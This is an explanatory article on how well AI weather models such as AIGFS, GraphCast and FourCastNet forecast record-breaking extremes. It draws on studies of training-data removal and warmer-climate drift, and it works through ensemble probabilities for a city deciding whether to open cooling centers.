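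These results are less informative about AIGEFS. Its test version had too little spread in the first ten days of the forecast, and an ensemble with that flaw is likely to miss record-breaking weather.

The study also covers only one year and one variable, and Zhang and colleagues note that results often depend on the event. AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. According to Physics World, the group is now also testing AI ensembles.

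*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares forecasts of the same record-breaking events by several AI models and HRES, all from the same 708 starting times. The design would suit NOAA's models, but the events are from 2022, and NOAA trained its networks on GDAS analyses up to 1 September of that year. Repeating the test with AIGFS would therefore mean testing it on weather from its training data. A fair test needs records from after the training period, and NOAA doesn't appear to have published such a test.

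With its sharper forecasts, AIGFS 1.1 should predict extremes more often than the GraphCast version in these studies, including some that don't happen.

### What happens without the strongest storms

Studies of past records can't show exactly what a network learned from similar events. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing events from the training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, another on data without tropical cyclones of category 3 or above, and others on data that excluded such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific.

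The researchers then ran all the versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The network trained without any strong cyclones couldn't forecast these storms accurately, although its everyday forecasts were about as good as the others'. It had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to stronger ones. The networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin had some skill in that basin, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

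FourCastNet has a different architecture from GraphCast, so the details of the result may not apply to GraphCast. But some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in GraphCast when they studied the Dubai storm of April 2024. The storm brought about twice as much rain as any event in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead. The researchers concluded that GraphCast had learned from comparable storms in other parts of the world, and they found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

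This is plausible for a network that applies the same parameters everywhere. It suggests that AIGFS can forecast a local record if similar weather has occurred somewhere else, such as Arabian rainfall that would be ordinary in the wet tropics. An event stronger than anything in the global record would be much harder to forecast.

Climate change makes local records more common, but AI forecasts still seem to be useful in a warmer climate. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, started three AI models from simulated weather in a climate 2.9 °C warmer. The models still made skillful forecasts, but two drifted toward the cooler climate of their training data. The researchers attribute part of the temperature errors to missing information about the ocean and land surface, which GraphCast also lacks. A small drift like this would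 matter most on days when the temperature is close to a record.

*Press Release 040/2026* (2026) from KIT, Zhang and colleagues' institute, describes several possible remedies. Developers could add simulated extremes to the training data, adopt training methods from the statistics of rare events, or combine AI with physics-based models.

### When the forecasts disagree

When the two models disagree, a forecaster can first check whether both are able to represent the event. If the RRFS shows a line of violent storms tomorrow and AIGFS shows light rain, the AIGFS map is weak evidence against the storms because AIGFS can't represent them well. That reason for preferring a physics-based model doesn't apply to the position of a front five days ahead, which is also beyond the RRFS's forecast range.

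For a heatwave, the ensembles give more information than two single maps. If 10 of the 31 GEFS members exceed the record but only 2 of the 31 AIGEFS members do, the probabilities are 32% and 6%, and pooling all 62 members gives 19%. Since AI forecasts of record heat may be too mild, a forecaster could reasonably stay above 19%, unless GEFS has recently been too warm in that area. ECMWF's models provide a more independent check.

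A city can often decide what to do without settling this disagreement. If opening cooling centers costs $50,000 and would prevent $400,000 of harm in a record heatwave, opening them pays off on average once the probability of a record exceeds 12.5%. The GEFS and pooled probabilities are above that threshold, and the AIGEFS probability is below it. To make this decision, the city needs the probability as well as the most likely temperature. In *Changes to NWS Operations for 2026*, Main describes National Weather Service forecasters moving in this direction, spending less time on a single forecast and more on communicating the range of possible weather.
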